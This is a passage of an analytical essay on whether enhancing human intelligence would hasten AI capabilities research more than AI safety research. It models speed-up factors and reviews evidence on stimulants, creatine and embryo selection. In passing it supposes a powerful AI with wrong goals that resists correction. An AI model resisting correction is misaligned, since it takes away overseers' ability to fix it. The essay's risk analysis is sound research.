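# Would enhancing human intelligence speed up AI development more than AI safety?

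## The concern and the ideas it rests on

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide. Researchers who used it should make discoveries sooner. The concern is that some fields would gain much more than others, and that artificial intelligence (AI) would gain more than most. Progress in AI may depend heavily on hard thinking, and AI researchers may adopt enhancements early. Enhancement might then speed up the development of very powerful AI systems more than the development of methods for keeping them safe, so that people would have these systems before they knew how to control them.

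### What counts as enhancement

The word "healthy" distinguishes enhancement from medicine. Enhancement tries to raise the intelligence of people who have nothing wrong with them. Iodised salt protects children's intelligence where diets lack iodine, and so does removing lead from their surroundings where it is poisoning them, but these measures aren't enhancement because they prevent or repair a harm.

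Human intelligence enhancement comes in four main forms. Drugs and supplements alter the brain's chemistry or energy supply. Examples are modafinil, a prescription medicine for sleep disorders that some students take to study, and creatine, a compound found in meat and fish and sold as a powder. Embryo selection and gene editing work before birth, by choosing among embryos according to their genes or by changing the genes themselves. In *New cause area*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence and posts as TsviBT (2026), calls technology that gives parents such choices "reprogenetics". Brain implants connect neurons to a computer through electrodes, with the long-term hope of adding to what the brain can do unaided. Software and AI assistants do part of a person's thinking without changing the brain.

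Most discussions of these methods state their potential effects in IQ points. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. An effect size is a difference between groups expressed in standard deviations, so an effect size of 0.2 on an IQ test means 3 points. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen (2026) uses IQ because it is fairly easy to measure, but grants that it is far from capturing everything about a person's ability to solve problems.

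Strong intelligence amplification means enhancement large enough to turn an average person into a gifted one, roughly 30 IQ points or more. Benson-Tilsen has gains of 30 or 50 points in mind, but the phrase has no settled threshold. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay that Benson-Tilsen cites, sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur naturally about once in a trillion births. We can infer little about a gain of 30 points from an argument about what people at that level could achieve, and even less about a pill that adds two or three.

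### Capabilities research, safety research and the order of arrival

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. Its furthest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Benson-Tilsen places this research on a spectrum. Exploratory ("Blue") research, at one end, looks for new ideas about how minds and learning work, which someone can do with an ordinary computer and good colleagues. Large-scale training ("Red") research, at the other end, applies very large amounts of computing power to methods that have already shown promise. Benson-Tilsen admits that a single dimension is a crude way to divide the field. The distinction matters because greater intelligence might help exploratory research a great deal but do rather little for a team that is waiting for computing power.

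Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing catastrophe. Its core is alignment research, which concerns the systems' own goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes an early definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In practice, safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and a company may fund it for that reason alone.

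Many researchers care less about how fast AI development and safety work advance than about whether safety methods are ready before powerful AI is. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what broke. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or permanent ruin for civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), lists the futility of trial and error among their distinguishing features, since there is no second attempt after such a disaster. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals could pose this type of risk if it could resist correction. Safety methods that arrived five years after the system would then be useless. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, likewise writes that disastrous consequences seem likely if powerful AI comes before a method of ensuring its safety.

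How much the order matters depends on how dangerous one thinks unaligned AGI is. Benson-Tilsen assumes it would kill everyone, but the concern about enhancement requires only that catastrophe be appreciably more likely when safety methods come late. Getting the order right would still leave other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI systems overpowering humanity as one of several grand challenges. Another is a takeover by whichever people control the most capable systems, and an AI that did exactly what its owners intended would not prevent that.

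### Differential technological development

Bostrom's 2002 article also named the preference for a good order "differential technological development." (Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the term and its definition are already in the article.) Bostrom argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent it, because the world contains many independent powers and only limited surveillance. For some technologies, such as destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the sequence. Bostrom therefore recommends trying to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines and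 antiviral drugs while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares a ban to a lock, which is worth having even though it won't keep out a determined burglar. He also points out that opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or delayed certain nuclear technologies without any law against them. This seems right, but Bostrom could accept it, since delay is half of what he asks for.

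The harder problem is deciding which technologies belong on which list. Sandberg describes several kinds that can make another technology less dangerous. Some modify the hazard itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. Others only limit the damage, as when a city acquires a vaccine against a pathogen it cannot eliminate. Others replace the dangerous technology with something that does the same job. Low-emission technologies belong to this last group. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) use them to show how managing the timing of technological developments can reduce harm, and propose a similar approach for AI and synthetic biology. It is easier to identify what a technology is meant to replace in energy, where solar panels substitute for power stations, than in those two fields.

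Cognitive enhancement has no such target, because it affects the risk only through the people who are enhanced and the work they do. Sandberg warns that the strategy is less likely to succeed with general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. He counts human enhancement among the technologies whose overall value is unsettled or deeply contested. Nielsen has met the same disagreement over brain-computer interfaces. Some well-informed people call them obviously defensive because they might put humans on a more equal footing with future AI, while others call them obviously offensive. Nielsen points out that companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate individuals.

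In 2002, Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing it as vigorously as possible. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that enhancement can make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions. The problem at issue here is broader, because it doesn't require evil people. A conscientious engineer who thinks more clearly and finishes a more powerful model a year early changes the order in which technologies arrive just as surely. Bostrom's list also included superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would include it, and wonders whether such lists mostly reflect what people were worried about when they wrote them.

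The article contains the beginnings of a better test. Bostrom writes that developments that advance offence and defence equally are "neutral" from a security perspective, unless they are made by countries one trusts. The natural way to apply this to enhancement is to compare fields by their speed-up factors, meaning each field's rate of progress with enhancement divided by its rate without it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that at the present pace adequate safety methods are 20 years away and AGI is 25 years away, which gives safety a five-year lead. If enhancement speeds up both safety and capabilities research by a factor of 1.5, the safety methods arrive in 13.3 years and AGI in 16.7, so the lead shrinks to 3.3 years. If it speeds up capabilities research by 1.5 but safety research by only 1.1, AGI arrives in 16.7 years and the safety methods in 18.2. That outcome is worse than having no enhancement,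 even though both fields move faster.

With these starting dates, AGI arrives before safety whenever the capabilities factor is more than 1.25 times the safety factor (25 divided by 20). Enhancement can also help: if AGI were due in 20 years and safety in 25, a large enough advantage for safety research would put safety first. The order therefore depends on the ratio between the two factors, and we can't infer that ratio from knowing that enhancement accelerates science in general. These calculations assume that enhancement begins at once and that the two fields advance independently, though they are not fully independent because they share people and ideas.

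### How the question has come up

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, published short notes on whether amplifying human intelligence would help or hinder the creation of safe AI. Bostrom returned to the subject in a section of *Superintelligence* (2014) on rates of change and cognitive enhancement.

George Altman stated the concern directly in a 2022 profile of cognitive enhancement research, written for people deciding where charitable money does the most good. Altman was a junior doctor in the United Kingdom who had worked on trials of creatine. The profile is now on the reading list of *Improving individual reasoning or cognition*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Most of the profile is about ordinary benefits. Altman modelled a hypothetical drug that raised IQ by 15 points and wages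 by 15 per cent, and found that paying for its development would do about as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. The model includes only income, so it leaves out any increase or decrease in existential risk.

Altman discusses AI in a later, openly more speculative part. Altman expects enhancement to speed up technological progress and, drawing on Bostrom's idea of differential development, suggests that some fields could speed up more than others. One reason is that different things hold different fields back. Enhancement should most help what Altman calls cognitively constrained fields, where progress is limited mainly by the difficulty of the thinking and not by money, equipment or time. Such a field may have adequate funding and plenty of attention and still be stuck on fundamental problems.

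The age of researchers could also matter, because younger people may be more willing to use enhancers. A field with many young researchers would then have higher uptake, meaning a larger share of its researchers using an enhancement. Altman also suggests that some fields have a long-standing interest in the subject and might adopt enhancers early, so they would start accelerating before others.

Altman then tentatively singles out AI as a field that may be cognitively constrained, so enhancement could accelerate it disproportionately. Altman adds that fields are interlinked, so part of the acceleration would probably spread to all of them. The closing list of research topics includes the effect of faster technological progress on fields such as AI.

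Altman states the worry clearly and picks out sensible things to look at, but doesn't measure any of them. Altman does not compare the ages of researchers across fields, report how many AI researchers use enhancers, or give evidence that AI is shorter of ideas than of money or computers. The argument also has a gap, because it compares AI with the rest of science, whereas the order of arrival depends on how capabilities research compares with safety research, which might be cognitively constrained too. Altman came closer to this comparison in a reply to a reader's comment, agreeing that enhancement could in theory speed up both AGI and alignment and admitting uncertainty about the balance of risks and benefits.

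Benson-Tilsen, who works in the enhancement field, has since asked whether amplification increases or decreases existential risk from AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published under the name tsvibt (2025), gives the reasons for expecting a decrease. The 2026 sequel lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of for expecting an increase, and asks readers to add any that are missing.

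## How one gain in thinking speeds up fields unequally

To work out how much enhancement would speed up a field, we need a rule that connects researchers' thinking to the field's rate of progress. Economists devised such rules, called idea production functions, to explain economic growth. These relate the flow of new knowledge to the people and equipment that go into research. Applying them to enhanced AI researchers is an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows which quantities matter.

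### From researchers to a rate of progress

In the simplest model, a technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people working on it, so a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this against data on computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole, and found that growth per researcher was falling in almost every case. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

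They divide research spending by the wage of educated workers to get the number of "effective" researchers the money could hire, so someone who earns twice the wage counts as two. Similarly, we can count a researcher whose output an enhancer raises by 10 per cent as 1.1 researchers. However, the method also converts spending on machines into researchers. This is harmless in studies of economic growth, but it would overstate the effect of enhancement, because an enhancer doesn't make machines more productive.

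*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats people and machines as separate inputs. It combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula that raises each input to a power, called its weight, and multiplies the results. The weights add up to one. If researchers have a weight of 0.8, 1 per cent more of them yields about 0.8 per cent more progress.

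### The speed-up formula

Suppose enhancement raises a user's research output by a fraction b, and a share u of the field's researchers use it. The average amount of effective thinking per researcher is then 1 + b × u times what it was. If thinking has weight s among the field's inputs and everything else stays the same, the field's speed-up factor is

(1 + b × u)^s

that is, 1 + b × u raised to the power s.

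In this formula, b is the gain in research output, and estimating it from a gain in IQ points or test scores takes separate evidence. The uptake u is simplest to read as the share of people in the field who use the enhancer, but the share of the field's useful thinking they do would be more accurate, since uptake by the best people matters more. The weight s is how much of the gain in thinking turns into progress, from almost none when s is close to 0 to all of it when s = 1. For small gains, the speed-up is roughly b × u × s, so halving any one of the three halves the effect.

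The formula assumes that everyone stays in their current field, but enhanced people might move into AI, or children who benefited from embryo selection might choose it as a career. Such a shift could easily outweigh a gain of a few per cent. The formula also leaves out compounding. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that a field that accelerates may become more lucrative and interesting, and so attract more money and people.

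Duplicated work is missing too. Bloom and colleagues discuss the possibility that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some of them do the same work. This would apply to enhancement if thinking better is like adding researchers, but not if it helps researchers avoid dead ends. I guess it does some of each, and the distinction matters most in fields where work is hard to divide.

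The growing difficulty of ideas is a more complicated omission. In the version of the function that Bloom and colleagues think fits their data, research productivity falls as the technology improves, and β (beta) measures how steeply. They put β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Where β is high, a one-off gain in thinking raises percentage growth only until the growing difficulty offsets it. Comparisons of finishing dates between fields are mostly unaffected, because in this type of model, reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed total amount of research effort. A constant workforce that becomes 2 per cent more effective therefore gets there in about 2 per cent less time, however steeply the difficulty rises.

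### A worked example

Let b be 10 per cent in both fields. Suppose 40 per cent of capabilities researchers use the enhancer but only 20 per cent of safety researchers do. Suppose also that thinking has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research, which needs a lot of computing power too, and 0.9 in safety research. Capabilities research then speeds up by 1.98 per cent and safety research by 1.80 per cent. The higher uptake in capabilities slightly more than offsets the greater weight of thinking in safety.

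Small changes to these guesses reverse the result:

| Assumption | Capabilities speeds up by | Safety speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.98% | 1.80% |
| Weight of thinking in capabilities is 0.4, not 0.5 | 1.58% | 1.80% |
| Uptake in safety is 25%, not 20% | 1.98% | 2.25% |
| Weight of thinking in capabilities is 0.8, not 0.5 | 3.19% | 1.80% |

The two fields speed up equally if the weight in capabilities is about 0.45, or if uptake in safety is about 22 per cent. A difference of two percentage points in uptake can therefore change which field enhancement favours, and nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which one it would favour.

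Douglas and Verstyuk offer a way to estimate s. If managers combine people and equipment in the most profitable way and pay competitive rates for both, economic theory implies that the weight of labour equals the share of income spent on pay. That share is about 0.80 in US research and development organisations and about 0.55 in the whole economy. Both are above 0.45, the tie point in the example, so either would favour capabilities.

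Douglas and Verstyuk's model, which gives computing power the remaining weight of 0.20, tracks the long-run growth of AI papers and patents fairly well. Papers and patents double about every ten years, while computing resources double roughly every two. The model fits benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, less well. Their benchmark index doubles every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of the world's computing power, which their model treats as constant, has grown. I don't think the 0.80 applies to the companies that build the largest models. A company that spent most of its research budget on chips would have a much lower pay share, so the same method would give a much lower s.

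When b is small and the same in both fields, doubling it roughly doubles both speed-ups and does not change which field speeds up more. With the starting values, the order switches when b passes about 140 per cent, because a low weight reduces a large gain more than a small one. At 200 per cent, where users produce three times as much, capabilities research speeds up by 34.2 per cent and safety research by 35.4 per cent. A pill could therefore favour capabilities in the same world where strong intelligence amplification favoured safety.

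### When better thinking has to wait

The Cobb-Douglas formula generously assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly 1. Progress can then rise without limit as thinking improves, even if computing power stays fixed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which the elasticity between computing power and thinking can take other values. Above 1, the two are good substitutes, and clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If the elasticity is 0.5, for instance, the speed-up factor becomes

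1 / (1 − s + s / (1 + b × u))

The speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − s), however large b becomes. A field where thinking has a weight of 0.5 can at most double its pace, and one where it has a weight of 0.9 can go at most ten times as fast. If effective thinking rose tenfold, the first field would speed up by a factor of 1.82, compared with 3.16 under the Cobb-Douglas formula.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks of this kind "weak links". In their model of the economy, infinite output of one task still gives finite output overall, because the other tasks hold it back. They model the production of ideas in the same way. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour in ordinary production, though the value in AI research may differ. In their simulations, which they describe as very preliminary, automation speeds up economic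 growth for decades, but weak links limit the gain so much that after 20 years output per person is only 4 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while humans still have to decide which matrix to invert. With enhancement, the computers would become the bottleneck. A researcher might pick the right hypothesis in an afternoon and then wait weeks for the computers to test it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats the tasks of AI research as complements, and notes that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to researchers' labour.

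The elasticity makes little difference for a weak enhancer. With the starting values from the example and an elasticity of 0.5, capabilities research speeds up by 1.96 per cent instead of 1.98, and safety research still speeds up by 1.80 per cent. The elasticity matters for strong amplification, where it determines whether a field with very able researchers speeds up greatly or reaches a limit. A low elasticity in both fields would favour whichever one depends more on thinking. If only capabilities research had a low elasticity, the advantage to safety would be larger still.

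### The race between the two fields

Suppose that at the present pace safety research needs 10 more years and AGI is 8 years away. Safety research finishes first only if its speedup factor is more than 1.25 times (10 divided by 8) that of capabilities research.

The starting values fall far short of this. With them, AGI arrives about eight weeks sooner, 7.84 years from now, and the safety methods are ready in 9.82 years. Even though capabilities research speeds up more, the gap shrinks by about a week, to just under two years, because a similar percentage reduction saves more time on a longer job.

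Gains this small can change whether safety is ready before AGI only if the two would arrive at nearly the same time. If AGI is 8 years away, the starting values would erase safety's lead only if that lead was about five days or less. Nobody can forecast either date to within a year, so a weak enhancer probably changes the chance that safety comes first very slightly, in a direction that is hard to determine.

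Even a deliberate effort to help safety would struggle to speed it up 1.25 times as much as AGI development. If every safety researcher used an enhancer and no capabilities researcher did, users would have to produce about 28 per cent more to reach that ratio, assuming a weight of 0.9. If enhancement begins four years from now, the required ratio rises to 1.5, because safety will have six years of work left and AGI four.

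AI may also become dangerous before AGI, which would make AGI too late an endpoint for capabilities. Jones argues that weak links could speed up the risks of AI even while they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can do great damage. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If systems dangerous enough to need the full set of safety methods arrive in 5 years rather than 8, safety has to speed up twice as much as capabilities. But a narrower system might need less elaborate safety methods, which would also reduce the amount of safety work to be done before it arrives.

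Now suppose enhancement speeds up both fields equally, by a factor of 1.25. Safety takes 8 years and AGI takes 6.4, so AGI still comes first. But AGI now arrives sooner relative to work that enhancement doesn't speed up. If lawmakers need 7 years to agree on rules for AGI, with or without enhancement, they finish about seven months after AGI arrives instead of a year before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which discusses research sped up by AI itself, argues that if every historical process accelerated uniformly, the same events would happen in the same way, only sooner. If only technology accelerates, the effect is like slowing everything else down. The paper compares a tenfold speed-up to keeping technological change at its usual pace while people are awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. By the same reckoning, a 1.25-fold speed-up would shorten a waking day of 16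 hours and 40 minutes to 13 hours and 20 minutes. That handicap is much milder, but lawmakers would have it every day until AGI arrived.

Benson-Tilsen lists reasons for worry without accepting all of them. One is a harsher version of the argument, in which building an aligned AI powerful enough to remove the danger probably requires the same advances in capabilities that make unaligned AGI possible. The aligned system would then probably come second anyway, and speeding up both fields equally would only bring the bad outcome sooner. This conclusion depends on safety being behind at the start, since an equal speed-up shortens a lead but doesn't reverse it.

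An equal speed-up can also change which field finishes first if the two grow at different rates. Suppose capabilities research effort doubles every two years while safety research effort stays constant. More than half of the work on AGI then falls in the last two of the 8 years, when the field is largest, so making it 1.25 times as productive saves only about seven months. The same gain saves safety research two years. If both fields became 1.5 times as productive, the safety methods would arrive after 6.7 years, ahead of AGI at 6.9. I find this the model's most interesting result, because enhancement could help safety even if it raised productivity equally in both fields. However, the gain would have to be large, and safety would lose this advantage if its research effort grew as fast as that of capabilities.

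Whether less calendar time is bad in itself is a separate question. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik asks whether a society that reaches a given level of technology quickly has more or less wisdom when it arrives. Tomasik offers the analogy of crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly, and imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing very rapidly to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but probably less than they did over the centuries that actually followed. The opposing argument is that present conditions are fairly good and could get worse during a long wait, for instance through another cold war. Tomasik lists cognitive enhancement among the areas where the balance is unclear. Wars, like lawmaking, run on calendar time, so an earlier AGI leaves less time for both.

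## How large the gains are and when they would arrive

The worked example assumed that an enhancer raises a user's research output by 10 per cent. Trials of drugs and supplements find small gains on short tests, mostly of attention, memory and reasoning, but they don't measure research output.

### Drugs and supplements

Most of the evidence is on the prescription stimulants modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, the last two of which doctors prescribe mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. The average effect size was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, which would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ test. Dextroamphetamine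 had no effect. Methylphenidate had its largest effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

Roberts and colleagues asked for missing data from 23 further studies and didn't get it, so their averages could be inaccurate. However, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pools 19 trials and gives nearly the same figure for modafinil, 0.10. Modafinil did not work significantly better at 200 milligrams than at 100, so taking more probably doesn't help.

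*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to real work. It gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a set of knapsack problems, which involve choosing items of different weights and values to get the most value within a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of items that people need a systematic approach. Each person attended four sessions at least a week apart, taking a placebo in one and a different one of the three stimulants in each of the others.

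People tried harder on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. But they were no more likely to find the best solution, which they did about half the time, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Each move also added less value on all three drugs, apparently because people searched more randomly. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. This is a bad sign for using stimulants in research, where the best people matter most. But the sample was small, and it excluded anyone who had taken psychiatric drugs before, so experienced users might do better.

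Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, had 39 men play 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to their strength. The men took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo on different days. All three drugs made them think for longer, and they lost more games on time. Over all 3,059 games, no drug improved their results, but when the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, the men scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

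Leaving out those games favours the drugs, because the drugs caused some of the losses. But researchers seldom have to finish a problem in 15 minutes, so the remaining games may be a better guide to their work. Klaus Lieb, one of the two principal investigators, says in Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* that other researchers need to replicate the trial before anyone can draw definitive conclusions.

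Creatine helps cells renew their energy supply when demand is high. An earlier trial in 45 vegetarians found an effect size of about 1, equivalent to 15 IQ points. Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, repeated the trial with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. Each person took 5 grams a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order. Creatine raised scores by the equivalent of 1 IQ point on a test of abstract reasoning and 2.5 points on a test of repeating digits backwards. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the other cognitive tests showed no sign of a benefit. Vegetarians gained no more than meat-eaters.

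Sandkühler and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.45, or nearly 7 points. Their result is strong evidence against the 15-point gain, but it doesn't show whether creatine adds a point or two, and neither do the reviews. Xu, Bi and colleagues combined 16 trials with 492 participants, some of whom had diseases, in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (2024). A 2026 review, *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, gives their effect size for memory as 0.31, but reports no significant effect on overall cognition and larger benefits for people who were already ill. A European Union food-safety panel examined ten studies in *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* and found no consistent effect.

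### From test scores to research

Researchers have to choose good questions, notice when an approach is failing and have ideas that others have missed. Attention helps with all of this, but it probably isn't what limits a well-rested scientist. Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which stimulants made people slightly more accurate on tests of processing speed but did not improve their planning or decision-making, which are closer to a researcher's daily work. *Doping in chess*, a 2026 review, attributes the memory gains in some trials to better concentration, and adds that all the effects are stronger in tired people. A stimulant might therefore help a researcher who has slept badly but do little for the same person when rested.

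AI researchers are also unlikely to be among the people who benefit most. According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of enhancement methods, modafinil appears to help low performers more than high performers and may impair creative and flexible thinking. Improving one ability can also weaken another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area, using weak electric currents applied to the head, helped people learn numerical material but made it harder to use that material automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

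The case for stimulants is better in work that requires persistence. Someone who checks a long proof or hunts for a bug might benefit from the extra effort that Bowman and colleagues observed. But most of these trials tested single doses, so they are weak evidence about the effects of taking a drug for years. For healthy, rested researchers, b could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to a few per cent.

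### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic differences on a trait. Parents who want a more intelligent child can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

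Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain is

i(n) × σ

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs. The factor i(n) is the average distance of the best of n random draws from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred therefore adds less than going from one to ten.

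The value of σ depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* presents a score from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. In UK Biobank, a large British health database, people one standard deviation higher on the score did 0.406 standard deviations better on a short reasoning test. Some of that difference comes from the families people grow up in, which embryos of the same couple would share. Among siblings, the association was 88 per cent as strong, or about 0.36. Siblings also have half the genetic variance of the general population, so the standard deviation of their scores is 0.71 times as large (the square root of a half).

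With unrounded figures, σ is 15 × 0.357 × 0.707, or 3.8 IQ points. The best of five embryos has an expected advantage of 4.4 points, and the best of ten has 5.8. The UK Biobank test is brief and therefore noisy. The Herasight study corrects for this and estimates the association between siblings at about 0.45, which would raise the gain from ten embryos to 7.3 points. The score works less well for people of other ancestries, and its effect in African Americans is about two-thirds as large.

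*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by an independent geneticist, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would gain at most 6 IQ points. The geneticist calls this an upper bound because it assumes the best polygenic score that the 2022 data on siblings would allow, and notes that a person's IQ typically changes by 8 points when retested after a month. That comparison understates how useful the gain is, since random errors average out over many children and a real gain does not. Herasight's uncorrected result is close to the geneticist's upper bound, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how to correct for noisy tests and whether 6 points is a lot.

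*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that polygenic scores explain up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, less than the 16.4 per cent for Herasight's. According to a summary of that study, about half of the predictive power comes from differences between families. If this means half of the explained variance, the gain from choosing among ten embryos is 3.8 points.

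Earlier estimates of embryo selection's potential were higher. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* that predicted IQs would vary by 7.5 points between embryos, about twice what Herasight's score achieves. They concluded that selection alone may have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* what a score could achieve if it captured the effects of all common genetic variants.

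| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with a much better score than today's | 11.5 points |
| Branwen, upper bound for common variants | 9 points |
| Herasight's score, corrected for a noisy test | 7.3 points |
| The independent geneticist, upper bound from 2022 data | 6 points |
| Herasight's score, uncorrected | 5.8 points |
| The sibling study, if half the explained variance remains | 3.8 points |
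| Branwen, best score available in 2016 | 3 points |

All of these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Branwen puts the usual number of embryos at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing, implant or reach birth. Branwen's model, which includes these losses, gave gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of IVF patients using the 2016 score. Scaling those results up to Herasight's uncorrected figure still gives a gain of only about 1 point. Couples who produced more embryos, perhaps over several rounds of treatment, would gain more.

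Companies that offer polygenic selection can still make it sound powerful without saying anything false. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four of them and quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of one, who thinks people would be interested in a tool that made their child three times as likely to get into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A rise of a few points in average IQ can have a similarly large effect on the share of people with very high scores. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and raising a group's average by 5 points nearly triples the share above that line. Raising it by 1 point increases the share by about a quarter. Even a small average gain could therefore matter to a field that draws on exceptional people, if enough parents used selection.

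### Gene editing and brain implants

Strong amplification would need either far more embryos or a different technique. If scientists learned to make eggs from skin cells, clinics could choose from hundreds of embryos, and Branwen expects this could add 15 to 30 IQ points in practice. Laboratories might also breed several generations of cells and select the best each time, which could produce even larger gains. Nobody has yet had a child by either method.

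Gene editing has been tried in human embryos, but not to raise intelligence. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away". Editing adults is harder, because the editing tools must reach cells throughout the brain and much of the brain's development is already over. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives 30 to 45 IQ points as an optimistic ceiling for adults, but this is a guess that no trial in people has tested.

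Brain implants have allowed paralysed people to move a cursor and type, but this restores lost abilities and doesn't make a healthy person think better. The same overview estimates that implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain, while a major gain in problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

### How long each method would take

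A drug can affect a researcher the same day. A selected embryo takes about 20 to 25 years to become an adult with years of training. The first child from an embryo selected with polygenic scores was born in 2020, according to Branwen, so that child could be doing research in the early 2040s.

| Method | Further development needed | Delay before it affects research |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | None | Hours |
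| Creatine | None | Weeks |
| Selection among a few embryos | None | 20 to 25 years |
| Selection among hundreds of embryos | More than 5 years | Another 20 to 25 years |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | More than 10 years | Another 20 to 25 years |
| Editing many genes in embryos | Quite a few years | Another 20 to 25 years |
| Strong amplification of adults | Probably decades | Months or years |

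Branwen estimated the development times for the two advanced forms of selection. The estimate for adults is from Benson-Tilsen, who discusses timing in a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help. Adult methods would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but each experiment could take months or years, whereas for genetic methods billions of living people already provide evidence about what works. Benson-Tilsen would probably switch to adult methods if someone funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AI could shorten the laboratory work for any of these methods, but children would still take as long to grow up.

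### Whether AGI will come too soon

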